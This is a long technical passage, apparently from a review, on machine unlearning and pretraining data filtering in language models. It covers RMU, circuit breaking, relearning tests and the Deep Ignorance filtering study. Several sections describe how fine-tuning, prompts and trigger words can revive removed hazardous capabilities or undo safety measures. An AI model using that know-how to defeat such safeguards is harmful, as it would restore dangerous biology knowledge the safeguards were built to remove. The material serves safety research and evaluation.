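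### The wrapper account

Jain and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in networks small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a small GPT-style model on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter appears. In one version, nearly all the counting examples in pre-training involved counting a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore succeed by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

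After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons revived the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper, a local change that transforms the result of an older capability without replacing it.

Further training also revived the old skill. When pre-training had included enough examples of both letters, the fine-tuned models relearned how to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the version with few b's, relearning took about 3,000 steps, a modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count b's from the start.

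Fine-tuning can change the old capability itself instead of adding a wrapper around it. Jain and colleagues also studied models whose weights they had compiled from a hand-written program, so they knew exactly how each one worked. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate left the original attention pattern in place. A higher learning rate changed it, but only when the model could not use the old capability as a shortcut on the training data.

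They then studied models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to avoid twists. The table shows how often twists appeared as the models were retrained to write them. It covers models fine-tuned at two learning rates with the protocol that suppressed twists most, and a model whose pre-training data contained no twists.

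| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the published percentages match multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. In that case, the gap between 44% and 31% is a difference of two stories. The loss curves are stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

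### Copying a model that never had the capability

If the wrapper account is right, a model could exactly match the outputs of one that never learned a capability and still have that capability. Lee and colleagues tested this. They trained two 100-million-parameter models of the same design, one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, the other on only the English. Korean was the capability to remove, and the English-only model was the reference for a model never trained on it.

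Next, they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the English-only model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability that the copying model gives to it. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree on every token. Uniform random targets push a model towards an unnatural kind of ignorance, but here the target was the prediction of a model that really didn't know Korean.

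A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same predictions on the same text. The divergence fell close to zero for both copies. The outputs of all three models now showed competence in English and none in Korean.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at each of ten learning rates and tracked the best result at each point. At every learning rate, the formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The copy that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where 300-million-parameter models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

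The copy with random starting weights is an important control. It had the same teacher and the same training text as the formerly bilingual model, and almost the same outputs, so the copying itself can't have caused the fast relearning. The cause must lie in what the bilingual model's weights had kept from its earlier training. (Training a fresh copy in this way, but from an unlearned teacher, is also a removal method in its own right.)

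Gentle training can't explain the result either, because the copying in the language experiment used the same peak learning rate as pre-training and made a full pass over the English and Korean text, while ordinary unlearning took only 100 to 500 steps. The models were very small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in commercial-scale models.

The two models made almost the same predictions on Korean text but relearned it at very different speeds, so a score based on those predictions could not have revealed the difference. This is a serious counterexample to judging removal by outputs alone. Most unlearning methods also work by changing outputs, and at best they can match the outputs of a model that never saw the forget data. Lee and colleagues reached that goal, but the model still regained the capability.

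Common evaluations are much less demanding. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks use direct, isolated questions about the forget data and do not check whether more determined methods could recover the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a modern model for comparison is computationally infeasible, so evaluators rely on proxies that do not verify whether the information is gone from the model's internal representations.

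Even a model's outputs can contain more than these tests measure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, points out that a model may fail to produce a forgotten answer but still give it a high probability. Feng and colleagues describe another measure, the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. They cite earlier work in which this ratio for Harry Potter material was the same before and after the model unlearned the books through the generic-name method.

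### How RMU disturbs forget text

RMU shows how a detector and a disturbance can arise, because its loss function specifies the disturbance directly. The developer first chooses one layer of the network and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1. A constant $c$ sets the strength of the disturbance. Training then minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert z - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2,$$

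where $z$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, $z_0$ for the activations of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text, and $\alpha$ for the weight on preserving other abilities. The first term pulls the activations for all forget text towards the same random vector. The second keeps the activations for retain text where they were.

Satisfying both terms requires the layers up to the chosen one to distinguish forget text from other text. On forget text, the later layers then receive something close to the random vector instead of the information they normally use, so the model can no longer answer. But the later layers don't affect $z$, so this loss gives them no gradient, and any knowledge stored in them stays unchanged.

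Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, report results for a close variant of RMU, which adds a fixed random vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology and cyber questions in WMDP fell from 54.4% to between 25.1% and 26.5% across several experiments, about what guessing gives. Accuracy on MMLU fell much less, from 58.4% to between 52.7% and 56.4%. The method was less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, where a random vector lowered the WMDP score only from 64.4% to 58.8%.

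The vector has to stay the same throughout training. When the researchers drew a new one at every step, Zephyr's WMDP score only fell to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector in the same test. The algebra explains why. If the random vectors have length 1 and average out to zero, the average forget loss for the variant is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - (z_0 + c\,u) \rVert^2 = \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + c^2.$$

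This is smallest when $z = z_0$, which means that the activations have not moved. Measurements on WMDP text are consistent with this. When the vector kept changing, the activations had a similarity of 0.98 to the original model's, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When the vector was fixed, the similarity was 0.11. Random replacement tokens, however, need to keep changing, because a fixed replacement teaches the model a new false fact.

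A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any meaningful direction in the model, so adding it amounts to adding noise. Dang and colleagues also tried vectors that do carry meaning. When they used one associated with refusing requests, Llama-3-8B refused 100% of the harmless instructions in their test, up from 3.8%, so the effect spread far beyond the forget data. They acknowledge that their methods may be "superficial masking" and do not claim to erase knowledge from the weights.

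### Forget words as triggers

A detector for forget text may also respond to a single word in an otherwise harmless question. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong answers in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget data. Accuracy was 19.0% lower than the original model's after RMU and 50.9% lower after one version of NPO, even though an out-of-place wrong answer should, if anything, make a question easier.

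Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers. Unlearning accidentally does something similar by training the model to associate certain words with a scrambled internal state, which those words can then bring on wherever they appear. If this is right, a stronger disturbance should make the model's answers to harmless questions more fragile. In the experiments, accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as the researchers raised $c$, which sets the strength of the disturbance.

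They also propose a partial repair: adding a little random noise to the activations that the model must preserve on retain text. This recovered about a third of the accuracy that RMU had lost on the altered questions. They say it only blurs the boundary between text that triggers the disturbance and text that does not, and erases nothing.

The trigger effect is good evidence about how RMU blocks an answer, but it can't show by itself that the knowledge is still in the weights. A model could have a faulty detector even if the knowledge were gone.

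### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether the knowledge remained by retraining models on some of the unlearned facts and asking about others. They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent on forget text with ordinary training on retain text, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on retain questions by no more than 5% of its original value. For the last two methods, they also tried computing the loss only on the tokens that gave the year, which made no significant difference.

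The facts from pre-training came from three sources: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP. Many WMDP questions draw on the same information or test a skill, so Deeb and Roger filtered the biology and cyber questions aggressively, from 3,260 down to 785. For each source, they retrained the model on 628 unlearned facts and tested it on another 157. They express the result as a recovery rate,

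$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts after the same retraining}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The models unlearned the facts as plain sentences but had to answer multiple-choice questions about them.

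Most of the knowledge survived even at the lowest of these rates, the 88% recovered for facts from pre-training. That figure slightly overstates how much survived, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event years so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the held-out years was still high after retraining. The need to protect other abilities was therefore not what kept the facts in place. This is consistent with the toy model, where the facts survived without any retain data.

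### The correction on invented birthdays

Facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning behaved differently from facts learned in pre-training, although Deeb and Roger did not see this at first. They had taught a model invented birth years for randomly generated names, so that knowing one could not help it infer another. In the first version of the experiment, retraining brought back the unlearned birth years just as it had brought back the facts from pre-training.

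A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so the first two methods seem to have left little to recover.

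Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, and they cite the wrapper experiments in support. On this view, the model learned the birthdays through superficial changes, and unlearning reversed them. But the birthdays were random as well as recently learned. A model may store random facts separately from one another, which could make them easier to remove. The birthday dataset alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

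The correction is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as TOFU, in which a model learns facts about invented authors by fine-tuning and then has to forget them. *SoK* makes the related point that this new knowledge is separate from what a model learned in pre-training and easier to control. An unlearning method could do well on TOFU and still fail to remove knowledge from pre-training, which is mostly what developers want to remove.

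### Does the test teach or reveal?

An experiment also supports the estimate that an optimised prompt can carry the answers to a test. Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a copy of a small Llama model that had overfitted the biology questions in WMDP, then gave that prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not unlearned anything, so the gain must have come from the prompt itself.

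They also found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when those examples are in the format used for unlearning. Two testers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model because one knew more about how the developer had altered it. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much new information a test introduces and report results in several answer formats.

Deeb and Roger answer this objection by using independent facts, so the retraining set contains almost no information about the held-out answers. When they tested a model that had never learned the birthdays, the best score was only about six points above guessing.

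The researchers also checked whether the test would find knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The first half still held the knowledge because unlearning did not change those layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test also recovered knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to make it resist fine-tuning on harmful material.

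Independence is harder to establish for real facts. Deeb and Roger had no version of Llama 3 that had not been trained on the events in their list, so they could not repeat the check they ran on the birthdays. Feng and colleagues found surprising generalisation in TOFU, which suggests that apparently unrelated questions can share patterns. Still, a six-point gain like the one on the birthdays would be far too small to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

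Lee and colleagues answer the same objection by giving identical training to a model that had never learned Korean, so that both models had the same chance to learn from it. This comparison also suits skills that do not divide into independent facts, but a fast recovery might come from related structure, such as general machinery for reading Korean script, rather than from the full skill. Deeb and Roger's held-out questions are more specific, because a model would not know from a general familiarity with history that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and not in 1973.

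## How much is left when whole documents are withheld from pre-training?

Document filtering withholds the forget data before training begins, so that later fine-tuning has to teach the subject instead of reviving hidden knowledge. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune and which no developer can recall. Their filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology and learned it slowly during fine-tuning, but could still use the same information when it was in the prompt.

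### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's forget data for biology. They had a language model list the specialised terms in 15,231 of these papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms that appeared much more often in these papers than in general biology. The resulting blocklist had 6,178 entries, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly".

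The first stage was a plain text search, which takes almost no computation, and it kept every document with fewer than two of these terms in the training data. Documents with two or more terms went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimated the probability that a document contained the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers removed every document that scored above 0.0105, or about 1%. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and about half of that went into generating examples for the classifier.

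The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included many scientific papers. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of the documents from the web text and 9.36% from the later mixture. Their weak filter was the same for the web text but used the classifier to review flagged documents in the later mixture, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

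On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents (its recall), and 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the test also included web pages. O'Brien and colleagues give neither figure for the classifier, and they did not measure either filter on the actual training text because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

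### What the filtered models knew

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing scores 25% on both versions of the WMDP biology questions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
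| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

When the answer options were shown, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They scored close to chance only when the options were not shown. Training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions raised both scores by about two points and left the gap between them unchanged, so a lack of training on such questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

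Some of the remaining score probably comes from clues in the answer options. The weakly filtered model scored 57% on the 405 questions that the researchers had discarded as too easy to guess and 34% on the rest, which may still contain subtler clues. Some real knowledge may also remain, either from documents the filter missed or from ordinary biology that bears on the answers.

Scores on the general benchmarks barely changed, except on LAMBADA. The LAMBADA score also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training, so it seems to be sensitive to changes unrelated to removing biology.

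### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would come back by fine-tuning each model on the WMDP forget papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because the WMDP questions were drawn from the same collection.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that is applied after training. It trains small add-on matrices at several layers so that activations on forget text become perpendicular to their original values, while activations on retain text stay the same. A variant also searches for changes to the activations that would bring the unwanted answers back, and trains the model to resist those changes.

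Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower biology scores when the answer options were shown, and filtering gave lower scores when they were hidden. Fine-tuning on biology papers quickly brought the circuit-breaking models back to the unfiltered model's original level, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid much of their protection. The filtered models' scores did not rise after training on Wikipedia, and they were still below the unfiltered model's after all 305 million tokens of biology papers.

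Their scores still rose during that training. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. In their own summary, O'Brien and colleagues more cautiously claim resistance to tampering, and they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

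Circuit breaking held up better than filtering against some attacks that do not change the weights, such as putting 16 sample questions with answers in the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against a wider range of attacks than either did alone.

Training on the 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computation required would do little to stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be harder to get. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and text about real weapons would presumably need scarcer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents their own classifier had scored as most dangerous, and the models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers.

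Filtering looks much weaker when judged by how little fine-tuning it takes to undo it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on other medical papers.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can lower its loss considerably just by learning how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages and wasn't trained further on papers before the comparison, so matching its loss doesn't require learning all the medicine it had learned. WMDP tests specific facts, which take longer to learn. The figure of 300 million tokens applies to those questions and isn't a general estimate of how much training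 it takes to undo a filter.

### Training against the withheld text

Withheld documents can also serve as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to reach the unfiltered model's medical loss, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. When RMU was instead applied to the filtered model after training, the model needed only 150,000 tokens.

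In the relearning test, the model trained with gradient ascent learned medicine more slowly than a model that had never been trained on medical text. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Its loss on the correct answers to biology questions also rose more than with filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with plausible errors and the other with near-nonsense about cell organelles, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. By one measure the filtered models became slightly slower to relearn biology, but their scores on other tests often rose. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess answers. They also think the models learned no consistent set of false claims because each paper was rewritten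 separately.

### Using information from the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget data. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

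The remaining capability is a general skill rather than hidden knowledge. The models had learned to read scientific English and find an answer in a passage from text that the developers wanted to keep. A model could meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal exactly, with no trace of a fact in its weights, and still pass this test. Even a perfect filter would leave the skill in place, so better filtering wouldn't help.

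The results don't show that the filtered models could use such facts to plan an experiment. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so answering correctly mainly required reading. Planning would also require background knowledge. The filter may have weakened that knowledge, which may be why the filtered models scored slightly lower with the abstract.

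Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, probably because it disturbs the processing of biological text wherever that text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract. This may be because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the information that the filter had withheld.

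*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, lists online retrieval among the reasons why changes to training data can offer only limited guarantees. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for a fact on a single web page, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many papers. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the model's ability to use retrieved information could be useful, because a company that runs its own model could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and give trusted users access to it through a database.

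### Anthropic's experiment on weapons text

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They express the result relative to guessing:

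$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%.$$

The filter lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, but this was a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

The difference in tests explains much of the contrast between the one-third reduction Chen and colleagues found and the near-chance performance in *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which let a model exploit clues in the options. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% and their filtered models scored 41.2% and 39.9%. By the same formula, these are reductions of 42% and 46%, not very far from Chen and colleagues' 33%. With the options hidden, the reduction is 84% for the weak filter and complete for the strong one.

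Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and small measurement errors have a large effect on the result. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points, which makes the 33% uncertain by five or six percentage points if the errors are independent.

The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, using a blocklist built from the collection of papers behind the test questions. Chen and colleagues used a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful text, and chose a threshold that did not significantly damage other capabilities. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1), but language models wrote all the test documents.

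That score did not predict performance on real data well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, did slightly better on the artificial documents, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second check on text that the small classifier had flagged. Models trained after this two-step filtering scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so they did not test how easily the missing knowledge could return.

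### Missed documents and unnecessary removals

Every filter misses some unwanted documents, which the model then learns from, and removes some harmless ones, so the model loses knowledge that people want. Critics of filtering object to both kinds of mistake.

The blocklist's 98% recall is weaker evidence against leaks than it looks. Nearly all the unwanted documents in the test were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not show which web pages it misses. The classifier's examples of unwanted text were also all in English.

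O'Brien and colleagues instead judge the filter by the trained models' scores. If many important documents had slipped through, the models should have scored well above chance with the options hidden. The scores also changed little when the classifier could return flagged documents to the training data in both stages of training. The two biology scores then averaged 30.5%, compared with 29.9% for the blocklist alone. This is reasonable evidence that the filter caught enough documents on the topics WMDP covers, but not on other topics. A filter with much lower recall could still fail, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a case in which identifying only half of the harmful samples was enough for gradient masking but not for filtering.

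The filters removed many harmless documents. To train their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it judged only 11% of them to contain the unwanted knowledge. If those pages were typical, roughly eight in nine of the web documents that the blocklist removed were harmless. The weak filter was more selective, but a random sample of the documents it removed from the later mixture includes a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code.

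O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how little this affected the benchmarks, and concluded that removing too little is the more common danger. That conclusion is fair for general ability, but the benchmarks can't measure everything that was lost. Their test of harmless biology left out MMLU's virology questions because these overlapped too much with the forget data, but a doctor or vaccine researcher might need that knowledge. The weak filter also removed papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease.

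In other experiments, the unintended damage was in neighbouring fields. Chen and colleagues found that the main side effect of aggressive filtering was weaker performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss on answers to biology questions about a third as much as on answers to medical questions, and hardly changed it on general questions. Some of this damage is unavoidable because medicine and biology share facts, but some comes from discarding a whole document because of a few sentences. Rathi and Radford try to avoid the latter by withholding only the unwanted tokens.

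## What changes if only the unwanted tokens are withheld?

Token filtering can remove the medical words from a web page and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford tested this by withholding medicine from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve biology. In their largest models, token filtering removed far more medical ability than document filtering and made relearning slower, with a small loss of biology ability. A later replication also found slower relearning, but by a much smaller margin.

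Filtering whole documents is imprecise. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and by their classifier's count only about 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. So it removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical sentences scattered through the pages it kept. Scattered sentences can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional short passages in its otherwise English training text.

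### Masking the loss or hiding the word

Suppose a classifier reads "She took warfarin, cut herself shaving and bled for an hour" and labels only "warfarin", the name of a drug that slows clotting, as medical. A real classifier would probably label more. Rathi and Radford tried two treatments for labelled tokens. Loss masking leaves the word in the text but computes no loss for predicting it. The other, which they call removal, also computes no loss but replaces the word with a fixed placeholder that means "hidden". The table compares both with ordinary training and with random-token replacement.

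| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict after "She took" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | She took warfarin, cut herself shaving… | "warfarin" |
| Loss masking | She took warfarin, cut herself shaving… | Nothing from this sentence |
| Placeholder | She took (hidden), cut herself shaving… | Nothing from this sentence |
| Random token | She took lantern, cut herself shaving… | "lantern" |

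In symbols, both of their treatments minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid c_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_t$ is the text the model reads before it, $m_t$ is 0 for labelled tokens and 1 for all others, and $n$ is the number of tokens that count. The treatments share the same $m_t$ and differ only in $c_t$.

With loss masking, the model can still use "warfarin" to predict "bled for an hour" at the end of the sentence, and it makes better predictions if it learns that people who take warfarin bleed easily. It can therefore learn what the drug does without learning to write its name. The placeholder prevents this, because the context then shows only that she took something. It also makes the context less coherent, so some of the harmless words are harder to predict.

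A random token destroys the context as thoroughly as the placeholder does, but it also trains the model to make a false prediction. The placeholder is excluded from the loss, so it doesn't push the model towards predicting "lantern" or guessing uniformly after "She took". The model instead predicts a continuation based on the rest of its training text, perhaps "a" or "notes", which is roughly what a model that had never seen any medical text would predict. The placeholder also never occurs as an ordinary word, so it doesn't make the model rely less on genuine words, as random tokens can.

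Leaving a word out of the loss makes the model less likely to predict it. If the classifier labels "warfarin" wherever it appears, the word is never the correct token at a position that counts toward the loss, so training only lowers its logit. The model's loss on medical text then rises even if the model understands the word. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring loss makes loss masking look more effective than it is for this sort of reason, and they also tested their largest models on exam questions and written answers.

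### Finding the medical tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token in the corpus, and nobody had a large collection of text labelled that finely. The researchers first defined medicine, mostly by the topics in the exams they planned to use. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices, physiology and virology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, among other topics. Because the definition was drawn from the exams, the filter is suited to those exams, much as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* suited the WMDP questions.

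They then labelled a sample of text using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active on any one token. Features often respond to a recognisable topic. The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. One language model described each feature, and another classified the descriptions as medical or not. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600 medical ones.

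A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature was not enough, because ordinary biochemistry can also activate a broad health feature. The label then spread to any neighbouring token with at least one active medical feature, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" can therefore receive the label, not just "catheter".

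Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a smaller classifier to predict these labels, using 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A linear probe on their joined activations classifies each token as medical or not. Reading in both directions helps because the words that show whether a "virus" infects people or computers may come after it.

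On held-out web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. A probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model of 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are noisy, so a classifier could lose points for being right where the labels are wrong. The researchers therefore also trained models on text filtered by each classifier, with 20% of tokens withheld in every case, and found that the classifiers with higher scores made better filters.

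### How much medicine the models had left

To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, Rathi and Radford varied how much each one withheld, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers, so a developer could remove the same amount of medical knowledge and keep more knowledge of biology.

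The gap between the filters was largest in the biggest models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 7,000-fold with the placeholder and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The reason lies in how quickly each kind of model improves. Suppose that an ordinary model trained with compute $C$ has a medical loss of $aC^{-\alpha}$ and a filtered model has a loss of $bC^{-\beta}$. The filtered model matches an ordinary model trained with less compute, $C_b$, when $aC_b^{-\alpha} = bC^{-\beta}$. The slowdown is then

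$$\frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha},$$

which grows with compute whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, as the researchers found for medicine. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. But the filtered models would still get better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the ordinary ones.

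The 7,000-fold figure is inexact because it depends on extending the compute curve to models smaller than any ordinary model the researchers trained. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size, and their smallest ordinary model, with 61 million parameters, used about a 900th of the compute of the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text worse than that smallest ordinary model.

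The filters barely differ on medical exams. After the researchers trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects, all the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering gave somewhat lower scores than document filtering on the US exam and the medical part of MMLU, but scores this close to chance can't show a gap like the one in the loss. Token filtering lowered accuracy slightly on biology questions and not noticeably on other subjects.

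The methods differed more clearly in written answers. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to chat, asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct. According to the figure caption, relevance and coherence fell threefold and correctness fell up to 20-fold. The numbers may refer to different treatments or averages. Correct answers became rare under token filtering, and document filtering did less damage. None of the methods made answers to everyday instructions much worse.

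The published examples give some idea of what remained after filtering. When asked how adults get botulism, the ordinary model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning, but named the wrong bacteria. The loss-masked model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the placeholder model described it as a new cell that forms through cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models talked about temperatures in degrees. They retained the everyday sense of "cold" because the filter didn't target text about the weather.

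### Regaining the subject by fine-tuning

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched the ordinary model's, using whichever learning rate got it there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU needed the fewest tokens. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, loss masking 3 times as many, and the placeholder 13 times as many. Most of RMU's initial advantage in medical loss disappeared within the first few steps.

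The gap between loss masking and the placeholder is what we would expect from the warfarin sentence. A loss-masked model has read medical words throughout training and used them to predict what follows, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to produce them. The placeholder model also has to learn what the words mean, because the weights that represent them as inputs have had almost no training.

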